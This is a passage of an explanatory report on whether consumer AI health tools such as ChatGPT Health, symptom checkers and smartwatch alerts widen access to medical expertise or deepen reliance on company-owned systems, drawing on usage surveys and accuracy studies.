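# Does AI-assisted diagnosis democratise medical expertise or deepen dependence on proprietary systems?

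## What are consumer diagnostic tools, and what would it mean to democratise medical expertise?

Consumer diagnostic tools are software that people use themselves to learn what condition they may have or how urgently they should seek care. They range from online symptom questionnaires to general chatbots such as ChatGPT and the heart-rhythm alerts on watches. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) that more than 300 million people a week ask the chatbot health questions. Supporters say that such tools give everyone expertise that used to require a doctor, while critics say that they make people rely on systems that a few companies own, change and profit from. Both claims can be true, because "democratise" and "dependence" each have several meanings.

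The makers mostly avoid describing their products as diagnostic. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the part of the chatbot that draws on a user's medical records as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Microsoft attaches a similar notice to Copilot Health, yet *About Copilot Health* gives "what your symptoms might mean" as an example of a question to bring to it. Someone who types in a fever and a cough, and is told that it is probably flu but that breathlessness would be a reason to see a doctor, has received a list of possible conditions and advice on urgency, despite the notice. This report therefore defines consumer diagnostic tools by what people do with them.

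### How each kind of tool reaches an answer

The oldest kind is the symptom checker, which asks the user a series of questions and returns possible conditions and advice. Some symptom checkers follow a fixed tree that clinicians wrote in advance. For example, a user who reports crushing chest pain is told to call an ambulance, while one who doesn't moves to the next branch. Others work from probabilities. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, the free website Symptomate. Infermedica, which owns Symptomate, employs most of the research team. The site's knowledge base covers more than 900 diseases, 1,800 symptoms and 340 risk factors. At each step, the engine picks the most informative question and revises its estimates based on the answer.

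Take a woman of 45 who has had a cough and a fever for three days. She enters her age and sex and ticks the two symptoms. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that the engine starts her at 70 per cent for an ordinary viral chest infection, 25 per cent for influenza and 5 per cent for pneumonia. The next question is whether she is short of breath at rest. Suppose too that half of people with pneumonia would answer yes, against 10 per cent of those with influenza and 5 per cent of those with a viral infection. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, multiplies each starting figure by the matching share:

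- viral infection: 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035
- influenza: 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025
- pneumonia: 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.085, gives the new probabilities. A yes raises the probability of pneumonia from 5 to about 29 per cent, and the same calculation for a no lowers it to below 3. The question is worth asking because the two answers lead to such different probabilities. On Symptomate the median session gathers 32 such findings and takes about four and a half minutes. The user then sees the likely conditions and one of five levels of urgency: self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment, the emergency department or an ambulance. The level of urgency can differ from what the most likely condition would require. A viral infection is still this woman's most likely condition, at 41 per cent, but a 29 per cent chance of pneumonia is reason enough to send her to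 a doctor that day.

She could instead tell a chatbot that she has had a cough and fever for three days and ask whether to worry. Chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then adjust using feedback on their answers. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI reported that more than 260 physicians had commented on its models' outputs over 600,000 times. An LLM has no table of diseases and their probabilities. It builds its reply piece by piece from the text it is given, so much depends on what she mentions. It may ask about her breathing or go straight to general advice on rest and fluids, because no fixed procedure requires it to ask. She can also add that her husband had flu last week or that she is frightened, and the reply will take this into account, whereas a questionnaire may have no box for either.

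If she has connected her records, the software can also give the model relevant items from them, such as her medications and recent test results. The same fever would be more serious if she were taking a drug that suppresses the immune system. But OpenAI warns that a record may still list a medication after a patient has stopped taking it, and the record would then be misleading.

Infermedica combined the two designs in a chat version of Symptomate, in which an LLM picks out symptoms from the user's free text and translates them into standard medical terms, while the same Bayesian engine makes the estimates. This step can introduce errors. In an internal check of 2,500 messages, its precision was 73 per cent, so roughly a quarter of what the LLM extracted was wrong. Marecka and colleagues compared 116,890 completed sessions and found that chat users reported slightly more findings (a median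 of 36). About 13 per cent of chat users mentioned a stressful event, against 1 per cent of questionnaire users, largely because the chat opened by inviting them to describe recent changes in their lives. However, users chose which version to use, and only 54 per cent of chats were completed, against 73 per cent of questionnaires, so the chat figures come from more persistent visitors.

Sensor algorithms don't need a description of symptoms. The optical sensor in a watch shines light into the wrist, and because blood absorbs some of it, the reflection rises and falls with each heartbeat. Software times the gaps between beats, which become irregular in atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. Apple's original alert used one-minute recordings taken while the wearer was still, and notified the wearer when five out of six were irregular. Requiring five rather than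 one reduces false alarms but misses some people whose irregular rhythm comes and goes. For the woman with the cough, a watch might register a faster pulse than usual but would not name an illness. A watch checks for a handful of conditions automatically, whereas a chatbot will respond to any complaint but has traditionally waited for the user to raise it. That difference is shrinking, since OpenAI now offers "proactive updates" when new records arrive or a new trend appears in a user's Apple Health data.

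### From web searches to the launches of 2026

People looked for medical information outside the clinic long before generative AI. *Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) traces this history from mailing lists and search engines to the "e-patient" movement, whose members gathered their own data and expected doctors to discuss it with them, while doctors complained about "Dr. Google". Symptom checkers spread on health websites in the 2000s. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 led to rules giving patients free electronic access to their records. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, laypeople could paste those records into a chatbot.

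Hugo Campos, a patient advocate, turned to chatbots when his elderly father had a severe itching rash and the first dermatology appointment was months away. He gave several of them his father's clinical notes, blood results and photographs of the rash. They returned differential diagnoses (ranked lists of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and pointed to a possible link with his father's chronic kidney disease. Campos compared the answers, checked them through web searches and emails to medical professionals, and drew up a plan of diet, moisturiser and steroid cream. The rash improved markedly within ten days. This is a single case reported by Campos himself, and nobody can know how the rash would have developed without the plan. The method also took a lot of work in 2024, since he had to collect the records, compare the systems and find professionals willing to answer emails.

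In 2026 the large technology companies automated the collection of users' health data. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January, with a waiting list. On 11 January Anthropic let users of its chatbot Claude connect their records through HealthEx, a company that links patients to their hospital data (Fortune, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*, 2026). These personal connectors are the consumer part of Claude for Healthcare, which Anthropic built mostly for hospitals and insurers. On 11 March Amazon opened its health assistant to people outside One Medical, the primary-care chain it owns (The Next Web, *Amazon's Health AI is now open to all US customers*, 2026). Microsoft announced Copilot Health on 12 March, also with a waiting list (Gross, Hames and colleagues, *Introducing Copilot Health*, 2026). Google made its Health Coach, mainly a guide to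 fitness and sleep, available worldwide from 19 May.

OpenAI opened its health feature to US users in general on 23 July, but it reached Android phones only in November (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*). *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) traces the change to OpenAI's release notes of 19 November. The table gives the latest terms published by each company or reported in the press as of early December 2026, which for Claude are the terms at launch.

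| Tool | Who can use it | Health data it can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Health in ChatGPT (OpenAI) | US users on free and paid plans; web, iPhone, Android, desktop | Apple Health, Android's Health Connect, US hospital records, One Medical, Function Health (laboratory tests) |
| Claude's health connectors (Anthropic) | US subscribers to the Pro and Max plans | Records through HealthEx, Function Health, Apple Health, Health Connect |
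| Copilot Health (Microsoft) | Preview for adult US subscribers to Microsoft 365 | Records through HealthEx, wearables, Function Health |
| Health AI (Amazon) | US customers, on Amazon's website and app | General questions need no records; users can pass to One Medical clinicians |
| Google Health Coach | Paying subscribers worldwide, starting with Fitbit and Pixel Watch owners | Fitness, sleep and nutrition data; medical records in the US |

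The chatbots are available in much of the world, but the versions that work from a person's own hospital records are available almost only in the United States. Ahmed and Othman (2026) add in *The AI Health Arms Race* that Apple, which has reportedly been developing its own health coach, has scaled the plan back to smaller releases.

### How researchers test the tools

Most tests use vignettes, short written patient cases with an agreed correct answer. One might describe the woman above, breathless at rest, for whom a panel of doctors has agreed on a diagnosis of pneumonia and an urgent appointment. Researchers give the case to the software and score its answer. Part of that score is for triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Here, advice to stay at home would count as under-triage and advice to call an ambulance as over-triage. Under-triage can leave a dangerous illness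 untreated, while over-triage costs money and fills emergency departments, so a single accuracy figure that combines them doesn't show how harmful the software's errors are likely to be.

For diagnosis, researchers look at where the correct condition falls in the software's ranked list. If a patient has influenza and the software ranks it second, after viral infection, the first guess is wrong, but the case still counts towards top-5 accuracy, which is how often the correct condition is among the first five. This measure suits a doctor who will work through the list, but it overstates how useful the software is to a layperson who reads only the first result.

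Vignettes are inexpensive, and researchers can give identical cases to doctors and to software. But the author of a vignette has already decided which facts matter and written them down, which a sick person has to do alone. OpenAI relies instead on HealthBench, in which physicians write scoring guides for realistic health conversations. Replies earn credit for being clear or for urging care at the right moment, as well as for being correct. This is closer to ordinary use, but it doesn't measure what the reader does after getting the reply.

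What readers do next is also a separate question from patient outcomes, such as recovery, a stroke, admission to hospital or death. Researchers often measure intermediate results on the way to those outcomes. In the Symptomate comparison, 34 per cent of chat users who answered a closing survey said they meant to follow the advice on where to seek care, against 29 per cent of questionnaire users who answered. This intermediate result is weak because only 31 per cent of chat users and 6 per cent of questionnaire users answered, and the researchers did not check whether anyone followed the advice. Even a solid intermediate result may not lead to better patient outcomes. For example, a watch that finds more atrial fibrillation prevents strokes only if treatment helps the people it finds.

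### What "democratise" and "dependence" can mean

In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues identify four ways people use the phrase. It can mean widening the use of AI, widening participation in its development, spreading its profits, or giving more people influence over its governance. Seger and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict, and that democratisation involves more than wider access. For example, a public with real influence over AI might choose to restrict some uses of it.

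Medical expertise needs a slightly different division, because people can have expertise as well as use it. In the access sense, more people get advice. In the understanding sense, more people can follow that advice and judge whether it is sound. In the control sense, which corresponds to Seger and colleagues' governance, more people have a say over which sources the tool draws on, how cautious it is, and what happens to the data.

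Each sense of "democratise" has a matching form of dependence. People may depend on a tool for access because they have no other source of advice, so a price rise or the withdrawal of the service would leave them with none. Microsoft notes that the availability of Copilot Health is "subject to change". They may depend on the tool's judgement because they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. A fluent explanation in plain language does not remove this dependence, since a wrong answer can be just as fluent. They may also depend on the owner's decisions, which they have no part in making. None of this is new, since patients have always relied on doctors whose reasoning they could not check. It matters what supports that reliance and whether the person has an alternative.

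OpenAI's Health in ChatGPT does well on access and poorly on control. It is open to American users on the free plan. In January OpenAI promised that health information and memories would "never flow back" into a user's other chats. By July it had found that over 70 per cent of health conversations among people with access took place outside the dedicated space, and it redesigned the feature so that ChatGPT could use connected records in any conversation, asking permission first by default. Since September, new connections have followed a general plug-in setting that allows "low-risk actions" by default, though users can choose "always ask" instead. Those who had the older, separate project keep it. Many users may prefer the new arrangement. But OpenAI made each decision, and users influenced them only as customers, through their feedback and habits.

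Other tools vary in how much understanding and public control they provide. A watch can alert a wearer who knows nothing about cardiology without teaching them any. Campos learned a great deal from his chatbots, but he was already an experienced advocate, and he and his co-authors warn that people without the language, numeracy and technical skill will gain less. An elected government is ultimately responsible for a state-run symptom checker such as England's NHS 111 online, which gives the public some control over it, even if users learn no medicine from it.

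### The two positions

Supporters argue that medical knowledge has been hard to reach because doctors' time is limited and expensive, and that a tool eases that limit if it can answer questions at any hour, in the patient's own language and using their own test results. Campos and colleagues describe a shift in which patients bring analysis to doctors instead of only receiving it, and they call such a person the "AI patient". On this view, a better-prepared patient gets more from each appointment, and a patient without an appointment gets some help instead of none. Supporters see a company's ownership of the tool as a reason for good rules on privacy and safety, but not for withholding it, just as private ownership is not a reason to close pharmacies.

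Critics focus on the institutions that leave people without care. Barnhart (2026), in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, argues that a chatbot changes neither the price of insurance nor the number of clinics, and that by seeming to meet the need for care, it can entrench the conditions that created that need. The result could be two tiers, in which some patients see clinicians aided by AI and others have only a chatbot. Ahmed and Othman also worry about the power of a handful of corporations, which are competing for health data and consumer trust and designing mainly for rich, English-speaking markets. Governments elsewhere may be too weak to regulate them. When supporters argue that a chatbot is better than no doctor, these critics reply that policy causes the lack of doctors, and that a cheap substitute makes it easier for governments to leave that policy unchanged.

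## Do these tools reach people who lack a doctor?

The argument that consumer diagnostic tools widen access to medical expertise rests on four premises:

1. Clinical expertise is scarce, so many people wait for it, pay more than they can afford or go without.
2. Once a company has built the software, one more consultation costs almost nothing.
3. Patients are entitled to information about their own health, whether or not a doctor is available to give it.
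4. The fair comparison is with the care a person would otherwise get, which may be a web search or nothing.

If all four hold, the tools should do most for the people who get the least care. That would mean those people use the tools and would not otherwise have seen a clinician, which surveys can test.

### Who makes the argument

AI companies stress that medical care is scarce. OpenAI's policy report *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) notes that about ten American rural hospitals a year have closed or stopped admitting inpatients since 2010, and that 46 per cent of rural hospitals lose money. Price, as well as distance, keeps people from care. West Health, which surveys Americans with the polling company Gallup, found in 2026 that fewer than half could reliably afford care. In its survey of nearly 20,000 adults the previous summer, 55 per cent of households earning under $24,000 a year were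 making financial trade-offs to pay for care, as were 62 per cent of uninsured people. A chatbot can give these people only part of what they lack. It can explain a symptom, but it can't listen to a chest or take an X-ray, and OpenAI accepts that AI will not by itself reopen a closed hospital.

Patient advocates start from what patients are entitled to. Campos and colleagues value chatbots for answering in many languages and at whatever level the reader needs. Campos used one to translate his father's treatment plan into Portuguese so that his father could take part in the decision.

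Some physicians agree. Selanikio's *The Empowerment of Consumers for Health* (2025) compares AI tools with over-the-counter medicines, which already let people manage headaches, allergies and birth control without seeing a doctor. He adds that primary-care visits by insured Americans fell by 24.2 per cent per head between 2008 and 2016, and that the researchers who measured the fall suspected online self-care was one cause. But regulators approve over-the-counter drugs for stated uses, and chatbots have no such limits. Also, the fact that everyone has the right to use these tools doesn't show that the people using them are the ones without care.

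Some people in academic medicine compare chatbots with the care patients can realistically get. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, finds Americans' interest in chatbots easy to understand because they sometimes wait months for a specialist and pay hundreds of dollars a visit (Khaleej Times, *Frustrated by the medical system, patients turn to AI*). Laura Adams, a senior adviser to the National Academy of Medicine, told Scientific American that the alternative may be no care at all and that using a chatbot is "better than nothing."

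The argument has also spread to poorer countries. In *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, Okumu (2026), a Kenyan surgeon, writes that AI could bridge the gap between medical knowledge and what reaches a patient in a Nairobi clinic. But the evidence he discusses concerns a tool that clinicians use, so it is more relevant to improving clinics than to reaching patients who have none.

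### How many people use the tools

The most recent trend figure comes from KFF (2026), an American health-policy research organisation, which surveyed 2,480 adults between 7 and 31 May. Twenty-nine per cent said they used "artificial intelligence (AI) tools or chatbots" to find health information and advice at least once a month, up from 17 per cent in June 2024. Of all respondents, 7 per cent used them every day, another 13 per cent at least once a week and the remaining 9 per cent at least once a month. A further 31 per cent said they used them "occasionally", and the share who never did fell from 63 to 41 per cent.

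Other pollsters asked different questions. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports a survey by the non-partisan Pew Research Center, and Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* describes one by West Health and Gallup. KFF also ran a poll in early 2026.

| Survey | When and how many US adults | What it counts | Share |
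|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, reported by Fierce Healthcare | October 2025; 5,111 | Gets health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| West Health-Gallup, reported by Raynes and Maese | October to December 2025; more than 5,500 | Has used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF, March report | February to March 2026; 1,343 | Used AI for physical or mental health information in the past year | 32% |
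| KFF, June report | May 2026; 2,480 | Uses AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |

In May, 60 per cent of KFF's respondents used AI for health information at least occasionally, but a few months earlier only 32 per cent had reported any use in the past year. Growth can't plausibly explain a gap that size, so much of it must come from how the questions were worded. "Occasionally" has no time limit, and people may differ over what counts as an AI tool. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports Pew's finding that only 49 per cent of adults had ever used a chatbot. Some of KFF's 60 per cent probably had in mind the AI summaries that now appear above search results, which 55 per cent of the Gallup respondents who had recently used AI for health said they used. A fair estimate is that a quarter to a third of American adults deliberately use AI for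 health, and that more encounter it without seeking it out.

OpenAI reports larger numbers from its own records. In January, it counted more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about healthcare, and about 200 million a week, or one in four of its 800 million regular users. By July, the weekly figure had passed 300 million. OpenAI's own survey found that three in five American adults had used AI for health or healthcare in the previous three months, roughly double KFF's figure for a whole year. OpenAI defines the category broadly, including the 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week that Americans send about health insurance, many of them about bills and claims.

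Strictly diagnostic use is less common. In KFF's March poll, 27 per cent of adults had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about a condition, but only 16 per cent had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor. That second use matters most to people who find a doctor hard to reach.

### Which groups use them

Americans who use chatbots for health resemble chatbot users in general. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in late June for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). It counted as health users those who ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as understanding a test result. Asian Americans, people under 50, college graduates and people with high incomes were more likely than others to be health users, and Pew notes that the same pattern holds for chatbot use overall. Since older and poorer people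 tend to be sicker, familiarity with the technology seems to predict health use better than medical need does.

KFF's June report is less clear about income. Its summary describes AI use as more common among people with higher incomes or more education, but its detailed results show monthly use at about three in ten across income and education groups. Either way, poorer people are not using AI for health more than others. By contrast, 40 per cent of people earning $40,000 a year or less use social media for health at least monthly, compared with 31 per cent of all adults.

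Uninsured adults use AI for some health needs more than insured adults do. According to Healthcare Dive, Pew found that 11 per cent of uninsured adults used chatbots for health often or extremely often, against 7 per cent of insured adults, and the difference remained after Pew accounted for age and income. KFF found no difference by insurance in the use of AI for physical health, but 30 per cent of uninsured adults had sought mental health advice from AI in the past year, against 14 per cent of insured adults.

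Uninsured people use these tools more heavily but are still a minority of users, because only about 11 per cent of adults in KFF's May sample had no insurance. If Pew's rates apply, 1,000 adults would include roughly 12 frequent users without insurance and 62 with it, so about five in six frequent users would be insured. Insurance doesn't guarantee a doctor, but with so many insured users, these tools are far from serving mainly people shut out of care.

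Survey results on race and ethnicity are mixed. In March, KFF found no racial difference in AI use for physical health, but 21 per cent of Black adults and 19 per cent of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 12 per cent of White adults. In its May survey, Hispanic adults were more likely than White adults to use AI for health information monthly. Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis* cites Pew's finding that 39 per cent of Latinos used chatbots for health. KFF interviewed only 73 people in Spanish in May, too few to show whether chatbots reach people who speak little English.

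The main evidence for rural areas comes from OpenAI, which defined a "hospital desert" as a place more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Over four weeks in late 2025, it counted an average of more than 580,000 healthcare messages to ChatGPT a week from such places. These were a small share of all healthcare messages, at 4.15 per cent in Wyoming, the highest-ranked state, and below 1 per cent in most states. OpenAI does not say how many people live in hospital deserts, so readers cannot tell whether they use ChatGPT more or less than people closer to a hospital. Its figures are also inconsistent, because the state totals for "a sample month" add up to about 555,000, less than the average it reports for a single week.

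OpenAI also reports that seven in ten healthcare conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. But a clinic that keeps those hours on weekdays is closed for 73 per cent of the week. Even if people asked questions only between 7am and 11pm, spread evenly through the week, about 60 per cent would fall outside opening hours. The figure shows that people use ChatGPT when clinics are closed, but it is weak evidence that they use it because clinics are closed.

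### Why people turn to them, and what they do next

In KFF's March poll, the most common reason for using AI for health was quick or immediate information, which 65 per cent of users named as a major reason. Another 41 per cent wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36 per cent felt more comfortable asking in private. Fewer cited a lack of access to care. Of those who had used AI for health, 19 per cent said they could not afford a visit, and 18 per cent said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Since users made up 32 per cent of adults, each of these two access problems applies to about 6 per cent of all adults. That is millions of people, but the estimates come from only 458 users, with a margin of error of six points.

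These figures vary widely by age and income, however. Among users under 30, 38 per cent had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, compared with 6 per cent of users aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32 per cent could not afford a visit. In the Gallup survey, 32 per cent of those in households earning under $24,000 had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor, compared with 2 per cent of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

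HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of recent users in the Gallup survey did not want to pay for a visit, while 14 per cent were unable to. The access argument is strongest for those who were unable to pay. The others used a chatbot to save money they could have spent on a doctor, which may be sensible if the problem is minor.

Most users also see a clinician. In the Gallup survey, 59 per cent of recent users had used AI to do their own research before a visit and 56 per cent after one. In KFF's poll, 58 per cent of those who asked AI about physical health followed up with a doctor, but 42 per cent of those who asked about mental health did. Not following up doesn't always mean missing care, since many questions about diet or a mild cold don't need an appointment.

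Gallup came closer to measuring missed care. In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, 14 per cent of recent users said that information or advice from AI had led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen". Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, but 14 per cent of the quarter of adults who reported using AI for health is nearer 9 million. The 2,407 people who answered the question were more than two-fifths of the sample, so Gallup may have counted users more broadly there. Even the lower figure is large for a single month. Nobody followed these people up, so we don't know how many of the avoided visits were unnecessary and how many would have caught an illness.

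The Star's *Using AI for healthcare advice* (2026) describes two patients who consulted chatbots. Peggy Dahl developed a severe cough while travelling and suspected bronchitis. ChatGPT told her to see a professional, and an X-ray at an urgent-care clinic showed pneumonia. She thinks she would otherwise have delayed seeking care. Henry Dorgan hurt his knee soon after facing a four-month wait for another complaint. Microsoft's Copilot suggested a mild tendon strain and a plan of exercises, and he reckons he saved hundreds of dollars. No clinician examined the knee, so the diagnosis is unconfirmed. Neither patient was entirely without access to care. Dahl was far from her own doctor, and Dorgan wanted to avoid the cost and the delay.

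Their experience fits the explanation that Robert Shpiner, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in July 2026. In "Why Patients Ask the Chatbot First", he agrees with warnings that chatbots are inaccurate but finds them incomplete because they don't explain why patients use chatbots. Patient Care Online's *Rethinking the Physician Response to Patient AI Use, With Robert Shpiner, MD* (2026) quotes him as saying the attraction is "not that the tool is wise but that it is available". In an interview with Patient Care Online, he described fifteen-minute appointments, phone menus and being told to wait a week. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) summarises the commentary as treating chatbot use as a sign of systemic failures of access.

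Shpiner also links chatbots to falling trust. Patient Care Online's *Patient AI Use and the Decline of Physician Trust* cites a 50-state survey in which the share of adults reporting a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5 per cent in April 2020 to 40.1 per cent in January 2024. He argues that patients gain or lose trust through practical matters, such as whether they can get an appointment and how soon somebody answers a message, and he doesn't claim that one trend simply caused the other.

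The surveys support Shpiner if "access" means more than having a doctor. In KFF's poll, 28 per cent of users said a major reason for using AI was that they had received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. In Gallup's, 21 per cent of recent users had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider. These people had reached the health system but got too little from it. KevinMD's *Patients are turning to AI because doctors lack time* (2026) similarly argues, from within the profession, that patients want timely answers they can understand and the freedom to ask the same question twice. But some people would ask a chatbot at midnight however good their doctor was, so wanting a quick answer isn't always a sign that the health system has failed them.

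### Who is still out of reach

Tools that draw on a person's own records are more useful to people who already get care. Someone who has not seen a doctor for years has few records to connect, and will get much the same general answers as before. A watch or phone can supply data on steps, sleep and heart rate, but it cannot fill in diagnoses that were never made.

Geography is a harder limit. OpenAI's first release of the health feature in January excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) attributed to local rules requiring extra compliance work. The July release covered only the United States, and Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported in mid-November that OpenAI had given no date for other countries. People in those countries can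 still ask the ordinary chatbot health questions. Ayrin Santoso used it from San Francisco on behalf of her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke and the family took her to hospital. The case shows that advice can cross borders, though here a relative with a professional job in California sought it.

Access also depends on price. One more consultation may cost a company almost nothing, but the company still decides who gets which model. ChatGPT's free users get GPT-5.5 Instant for health questions, while only paying users can use GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI calls its strongest model for health. The gap may be modest, since OpenAI reports that the free model matched its best reasoning models of the time on its hardest health tests. Campos and colleagues had predicted a wider gap, in which paying customers would get models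 that could take in far more of a patient's history and everyone else would get more generic answers.

Lack of a device or internet connection is a minor obstacle in the United States. Ninety-seven per cent of adults in KFF's May survey used the internet at least occasionally, and OpenAI's health feature has worked on the web since its July release, though adding data from Apple Health still requires an iPhone. Lack of skills is a bigger obstacle, as Campos and colleagues warn. A chatbot can translate, but the user still has to describe the problem, notice what the reply leaves out and decide whether to trust it.

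### Second-class care, or better than nothing

Barnhart's warning of two tiers, with clinicians for some and chatbots for the rest, is partly a prediction, but the surveys offer an early test of it. If it is coming true, poorer people should be using chatbots in place of doctors while richer people use them alongside doctors. The Gallup income gap, 32 per cent against 2 per cent, fits that pattern. So does KFF's finding that 21 per cent of all adults under 30, who more often lack insurance, had consulted AI about physical health and not followed up with a doctor, about twice the share among older adults. But poorer Americans are no more likely than others to use AI for health, which doesn't fit the pattern and suggests that the inequality lies in what people use it for.

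TechTarget quotes Nicole Lamoureaux, who heads the National Association of Free and Charitable Clinics, saying that reliance on AI shows "there's a broken healthcare system". She expects this reliance to grow because subsidies for Affordable Care Act insurance have lapsed and changes to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, are coming. In her account, people lose coverage first and then turn to chatbots. A stronger objection is that cheap chatbots make it easier for governments to withhold coverage. That would need different evidence, such as an insurer or a state closing a clinic on the grounds that patients can ask an AI.

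Adams's reply that a chatbot is better than nothing is persuasive for people who would otherwise get no advice, since taking the chatbot away would not give them a doctor. But the reply applies to fewer people than it seems to. The 14 per cent in the Gallup survey who skipped a visit said they would otherwise have seen a clinician, so for them the chatbot should be compared with that visit. For most other users it should be compared with a search engine, which 68 per cent of adults in KFF's March poll had used for health information in the past year. A chatbot is also not always better than nothing. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* warns that where care is costly or scarce, a confident wrong answer can become a shortcut. Someone with no advice might have worried enough to go to an emergency department.

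Whether a chatbot replaces care or leads to it also depends on the services it is connected to. OpenAI's *Keeping Patients First* (2026) describes a study of more than 155,000 adults eligible for PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection. Some of them had access to a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, that explained the medicine and reminded them of appointments. Eighty per cent of those who used it came from racial and ethnic minorities, and users kept 66 per cent of their appointments, compared with 54 per cent for others. The chatbot directed people towards clinics, but its users may have been more motivated to begin with, so it may not account for the whole difference in attendance.

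Shpiner proposes something similar for ordinary practices. Patients would ask the practice's own AI their overnight questions, and staff would review the exchanges within a day or so and call anyone who seemed in danger, much as a nurse checks the previous day's emergency discharges. That would suit the majority of users, who already have a doctor and want quicker answers, but people without a practice would still be using a chatbot on their own.

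## How accurate are they when ordinary people use them?

For a chatbot to help someone who consults it without a clinician, it has to give sound advice and the person has to draw the right conclusion from it. Most accuracy studies measure only the chatbot's answers. In the largest experiment that also measured what people concluded, participants did far worse than the same software did alone.

Older symptom checkers were often wrong. Semigran and colleagues (2015) tested 23 of them on standard vignettes, and the correct diagnosis came first in only 34 per cent of evaluations. In *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues report accuracy of 20 to 40 per cent for such tools across several studies. They also report that symptom checkers detect emergencies more reliably than laypeople do but are not consistently more accurate overall. Early chatbots were not clearly safer. *Comparison of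 Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD* (2023) compared Ada, WebMD and two versions of ChatGPT with the judgement of emergency physicians on 37 patients. The triage advice was unsafe for 14 per cent of patients with Ada, 19 per cent with WebMD, 41 per cent with ChatGPT 3.5 and 22 per cent with ChatGPT 4.0.

### What models do with a written case

Models have since become very good at diagnosing from written cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes Microsoft's MAI-DxO, software that steers an existing LLM through a diagnosis step by step. MAI-DxO has to ask questions and order tests, as a doctor would. A separate LLM, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case and reveals details on request, and each test adds to an estimated bill.

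On these difficult cases, physicians with a median of 12 years' experience reached the right diagnosis 20 per cent of the time, at an average cost of $2,963 per case. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without any steering, was right 49.3 per cent of the time at $2,745, and its o3 model was right 78.6 per cent of the time at $7,850. MAI-DxO was about four times as accurate as the physicians and cost less. The same steering raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

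The physicians scored low because the cases were hard, so their score is a poor guide to how accurately a family doctor diagnoses coughs and sore backs. The Gatekeeper is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to consumer tools, because it has access to the whole case, understands medical questions and can supply any test result that MAI-DxO asks for. A person at home with stomach pain may not know which details matter and has no scan results to give.

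Judging urgency is a separate skill, and models are less consistent at it. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws 914 cases from five public collections, including health questions posted on Reddit. The researchers asked 12 models to choose one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. On the 527 cases with one clear answer, the models chose correctly between 53 and 85 per cent of the time. The researchers kept another 217 cases separate because the emergency physicians who rated them disagreed, so a sizeable share of real health questions have no single right answer to score against.

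### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, had people consult a model about medical cases. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key.

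Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom through an online panel and randomly assigned them to four groups. Each participant read one or two scenarios written as if the symptoms were their own, then said which service they needed and which conditions they had considered. One group used GPT-4o, another used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, and a third used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

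When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent.

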